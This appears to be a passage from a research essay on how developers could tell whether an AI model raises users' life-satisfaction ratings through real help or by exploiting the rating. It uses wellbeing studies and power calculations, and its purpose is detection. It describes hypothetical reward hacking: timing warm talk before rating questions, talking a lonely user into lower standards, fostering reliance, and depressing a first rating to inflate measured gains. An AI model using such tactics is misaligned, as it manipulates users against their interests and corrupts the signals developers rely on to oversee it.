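
A rating could stay raised if the conversation changed how the user sees her life. Schwarz and Strack argued that people judge their lives partly from what they think about most often. If an assistant talks about a user's friendships every day, she may start to think of them unprompted, including when she rates her life. ρ could then be close to 1 over a month, and the effects of repeated conversations could add up until her view of her life had fully changed. It is debatable whether this would still be an exploit. If she now notices friendships that she had undervalued, the higher rating is more accurate and she is better off. But if the assistant has persuaded her that her empty evenings are fine, she may rate her life higher and stop looking for company.

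Reliance on the assistant makes the user come back for another push, but doesn't slow the fading of any single one. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder over time about the conversations ending, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the same period, they came to feel less understood by the AI. People who talked about emotional topics relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Anderson and colleagues want developers to test whether repeated conversations deepen reliance, entrench a belief or increase regret.

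A user who relies on the assistant would usually have talked to it shortly before giving a rating, so her ratings could stay high for years even if each conversation raised them for only a day. These high ratings could also hide a slow decline in the rest of her life. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, found that sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, through less interaction with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, although the researchers corrected for this statistically. People whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may also have turned to the chatbots more, which could explain some of the association.

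Suppose such a decline lowers a user's life satisfaction by 0.02 points a month, while pushes keep her ratings 0.30 points too high. Her ratings would stay above their original level for 15 months. If she then stopped talking to the assistant, her next rating would be about 0.27 points lower than it was before she started using it.

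## Could the fall-back show that a rating was exploited?

If ratings rise after a developer releases a new version of an assistant, the developer could try to tell real help from an exploit by waiting to see whether the ratings fall again. A user who has joined a choir with the assistant's help will still have better evenings next month, so the rise should appear in the slowly changing component of her rating, which loses only about 2% of its influence in a month. If the assistant only cheered her up before she answered, the rise belongs to the occasion component and should disappear once the conversations stop.

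This test works in some cases, but it measures only how long a rise lasts. Some exploits last, and some real help doesn't.

### Four kinds of rise

Suppose a user would rate her life 6.0 without the assistant. Her rating could rise for four different reasons:

- The assistant helps her find a choir.
- It comforts her on bad evenings, which makes those evenings better but leaves the rest of her life as it was.
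- It talks warmly about whatever is going well shortly before each follow-up question.
- Over several weeks, it persuades her that lonely evenings are all she can expect, so she lowers her standards.

The table shows invented average ratings for each case. The first two ratings both come soon after a conversation.

| | After the first conversation | A month later, still using the assistant | A month after use stops |
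|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting help (choir) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Passing help (comfort on bad evenings) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Passing exploit (warm talk before the question) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Lasting distortion (lowered standards) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The assistant keeps renewing the temporary rises, so they are still there after a month, and only the final column shows which rises persist. The test can distinguish the choir from the warm talk and lowered standards from comfort, but not the choir from lowered standards or comfort from the exploit.

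Studies of chatbots have found short-term rises in mood that could be either help or an exploit. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better at that moment after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The study left open whether the benefit lasts. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of the model left people feeling 2.5 percentage points more positive than cold versions, but that benefit shrank with repeated sessions.

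A developer could try to tell comfort from an exploit by looking at when the warm conversations happen. They should cluster on users' bad evenings if the assistant is comforting people, and in the hours before a follow-up question if it is exploiting the rating. This check would fail if the assistant couldn't predict when the question was coming and had learned to be warm all the time.

Lowered standards are harder to judge. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a book chapter on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, treats life satisfaction as a comparison between people's lives and their ideals. A rating can therefore rise because life has improved or because the ideal has dropped. The chapter cites a 2014 study in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who became disabled later, even those who had been disabled for decades. Schimmack's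 explanation is that people born with a disability form their ideals around it, while the others have to revise ideals they already had.

An assistant that helps a newly disabled man find goals he can reach also changes his standards, but few people would call that a distortion. The lonely woman's case is different because company is still within her reach. Diener and colleagues wrote that how standards influence scores needed more research. A developer would need information besides the rating to tell her case from the choir case, such as how many evenings she spent with other people.

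### Ratings that fell back after real changes

People's ratings often return to their earlier level after major life events. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues compared people's ratings after an event with their own ratings at other times, using German panel data from 1984 to 2003. The table shows the estimated effects in points on the 0–10 scale. The unemployment figures include only people who were still unemployed.

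| Event | First year | Second year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Death of a spouse, men | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Death of a spouse, women | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

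By the third year, the women who had lost their husbands rated their lives as highly as before, but this doesn't mean that the deaths had affected only the moment of answering. Of the six events studied, unemployment was the only one that men showed little sign of getting used to. The long-term figures for unemployment are imprecise because they are based on only 70 observations for men and 33 for women.

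A housing experiment in Latin America found a similar fall after a clear improvement in people's circumstances. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) studied 2,373 households in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. A charity chose by lottery which of them to offer a simple prefabricated house with a raised floor and a proper roof. About 16 months after the houses were built, satisfaction with quality of life was roughly 40% higher among households offered a house than among the others. In settlements where the houses had been up for 24 months on average, the gain was 60% smaller.

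The two groups of settlements had been similar before they got their houses, although the lottery did not decide which group got them first. The improvement in satisfaction with floors, walls and roofs was also 41–55% smaller in the older houses, so wear may explain part of the decline. In the version they published in 2018, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga used a statistical model to predict that the whole gain in wellbeing would be gone after 28 months. A developer who applied the fall-back test over two years would have mistaken much of a real house's benefit for an exploit.

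Schimmack thinks some of this research exaggerates how completely people adapt. Many German couples live together for years before they marry, so their ratings before the wedding already include much of the benefit of having a partner. Clark and colleagues' figures fit this objection, since men were already 0.32 points more satisfied in the year before they married. In Schimmack's analysis of the German panel, people who had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.27, compared with 6.70 for people who were single in all three years. Those who were single in 2008 but had a partner in both later years averaged 7.30. These are comparisons between different people, so some of the gap may have other causes, but they don't show the benefit wearing off.

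The wedding itself may raise life satisfaction only briefly. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* found that couples who married were 0.23 standard deviations more satisfied than other couples one year after moving in together. The difference was not significant at any of the other four times, and neither was the study's main test for an effect of marriage.

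Real changes do not all fade at the same rate. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications on eight family and work events. The effects differed greatly between events and did not depend on whether people usually consider the event good or bad.

### How long a developer should wait

The effects of major changes fade over months or years, while a good mood probably fades within a day or two. A developer could therefore ask again after a mood would have passed but before the effect of a real change had faded much. If the effects of marriage and widowhood shrink by the same percentage each month, the figures for the first two years imply a rate of about 6–12%. The 60% decline in the housing experiment works out at about 11% a month, although the published model gives 20%. Most of the effect of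 a change this large should therefore still be visible after one month. A rise that has nearly vanished by then is much better evidence of a passing effect than one that has vanished after two years.

The effect of smaller kinds of help may not last a month. Schimmack's chapter cites a study of university students in which only events from the previous six months influenced their wellbeing. If an assistant helps a student settle a quarrel with a flatmate, she may take the peace for granted within weeks.

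The benefit of help can also seem to fade because the control group catches up. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that encouraged people to rethink their beliefs about a breakup. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group, an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations. The advantage had been larger after seven days. But among the 150 people who answered both times, distress kept falling in both groups after the first week, by 1.5 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the control group. The difference between these two figures could be chance. If it is real, the advantage shrank because the control group was catching up, not because the chatbot group relapsed.

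Most people eventually get over a breakup. An assistant that helps them recover sooner spares them weeks of distress, but the difference in ratings between people who had its help and people who didn't will disappear once everyone has recovered. Using the fall-back test, we would wrongly conclude that the ratings had been exploited, even if the assistant's effect on each person were permanent.

People may also start to use the scale differently. A man whose life has improved may start to call a 7 what he used to call an 8, so his rating falls although he is as satisfied as before. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that studies of adaptation may therefore overestimate it. It compared people's scale ratings with plots of how their satisfaction had changed over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose plots moved by more than one point in total, only 147 had plots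 that could show a return to the starting level. The plots rely on memory, so they may be wrong too, but they suggest that a falling rating doesn't always mean falling satisfaction.

### Retest correlations hardly react

A developer who already collects ratings might hope to detect an exploit from a drop in the retest correlation, since temporary influences make people's answers less consistent. Suppose ratings a few weeks apart normally correlate at .72, as they did over six weeks among long-standing members of the German panel, and the assistant pushes a random half of the ratings by 0.15 standard deviations. The expected drop in the correlation would be tiny.

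If we set the original variance of the ratings to 1, the pushes add:

0.15² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0056

The pushes on different occasions are unrelated, so they add nothing to what the two ratings have in common. The new correlation is:

.72 / 1.0056 = .716

To detect a drop in the correlation from .72 to .716 with 80% power, a developer would have to compare more than 200,000 users of the new version with as many users of the old one. Even then, the drop could have many other causes. Practice alone might have raised the six-week correlation in the German study from .55 to .71, a change about forty times as large. A push on every occasion would not change the correlation.

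### Comparing two versions of an assistant

A comparison of averages needs far fewer people. The developer randomly assigns users the old version or the new one and asks them to rate their lives soon after a conversation. A month after both groups stop using their assigned versions, everyone rates their life again. If the new version raised ratings by 0.15 standard deviations, but only temporarily, its users' average rating should fall by 0.15 standard deviations more than the other group's.

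Each user serves as their own baseline, so lasting differences between people drop out. In units of the squared standard deviation, the variance of the change between two ratings that correlate at r is 2(1 − r), which is 0.56 when r is .72. The number of users needed in each group for 80% power is:

n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.56 / 0.15² ≈ 390

Comparing single ratings would take about 700 users per group. Comparing changes would take about 630 if the users were new to the question and their ratings correlated at only .55. It would take about 1,560 if only half of the rise faded within the month, even with the higher correlation.

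A non-significant result would not rule out exploitation. With 390 users per group, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a study that found no difference could still have missed a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, two-thirds of the size it was designed to detect.

Random assignment is necessary because people who try a new version during a bad month will probably feel better the next month anyway. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such experiments are feasible. It reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. An even split would put about 327 people in each of these groups, close to the number needed here.

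The assistant must also be unable to influence the later rating. An independent organisation could send the question on a random date that the assistant doesn't know, but users would still have to stop using the new version well before then.

The developer could ask everyone to stop using AI assistants for a month, but stopping itself has effects. After the two-week break studied by Zhao and colleagues, participants were less lonely. They also differed from the control group in how competent and autonomous they felt, but this difference did not appear until two weeks after the break ended. It is easier to move both groups to the same old version for the last month. Any remaining difference must then come from what happened earlier.

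The figure of 390 includes only people who answer both times, so the developer has to recruit more. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants returned after two to three weeks. At that rate, recruiting 410 per group would be enough. In the year-long survey *Living with AI Companions*, only 37% returned. At that rate, the developer would need to recruit about 1,050 per group.

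Recruiting extra people doesn't help if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose a fifth of the new version's users stop answering, and their ratings had fallen by 0.75 standard deviations more than the other users' ratings. The true average fall would then be 0.15 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.75) larger than the one the developer sees, which is enough to hide the whole exploit. People who feel let down when the warm conversations end may be especially likely to ignore a follow-up question. The developer should keep asking people who have left the app, and check whether the two groups lose similar numbers and kinds of users.

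### If the later rating becomes the reward

A developer who trusts the later rating more than the first might train a model on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) supports this with an experiment. The paper trained versions of Llama-3-8B on either immediate feedback or feedback from evaluators who had some information about how things turned out. People then used the models to decide whether to buy something, and rated their satisfaction before and after learning more about the outcome.

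Satisfaction with the model trained on immediate feedback dropped sharply once people knew the outcome. After learning the outcome, people rated the other model 3.71 on average, almost as high as the 3.74 the first model received before people knew.

The later rating was better in this experiment because people had learned something that the model could no longer change, such as whether a product had the feature they wanted. A user who rates her life satisfaction again a month later gets no such information. If she has accepted that her lonely evenings are normal, being asked again gives her no reason to think otherwise.

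Training on the later rating would still remove the reward for warm talk whose effect wears off before the question arrives. But it would equally reward finding someone a choir and lowering her standards, and the second may be easier. It would also reward anything that brings users back to the assistant shortly before the later question, including reliance on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* names retention, engagement and trust as long-term measures to train on in future, and a user who relies on an assistant could score highly on all three.

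Rewarding the change between the two ratings would create a different problem, because an assistant could earn a high reward by lowering the first rating. If it dwelt on a user's troubles before the first question, her rating would recover by the second, and the recovery would look like lasting help.

A developer can keep the test useful by never training on the ratings used in it, for example by setting aside a random group of users whose ratings go only to an independent evaluator. The test would still become somewhat less useful if the developer kept trying new versions until one passed. With 390 users per group, the best of 20 equally good versions would appear about 0.07 standard deviations better than it really was, by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new users would remove this advantage. The second test would not expose a version that had passed by lowering users' standards,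 because the new users' ratings would stay up too.
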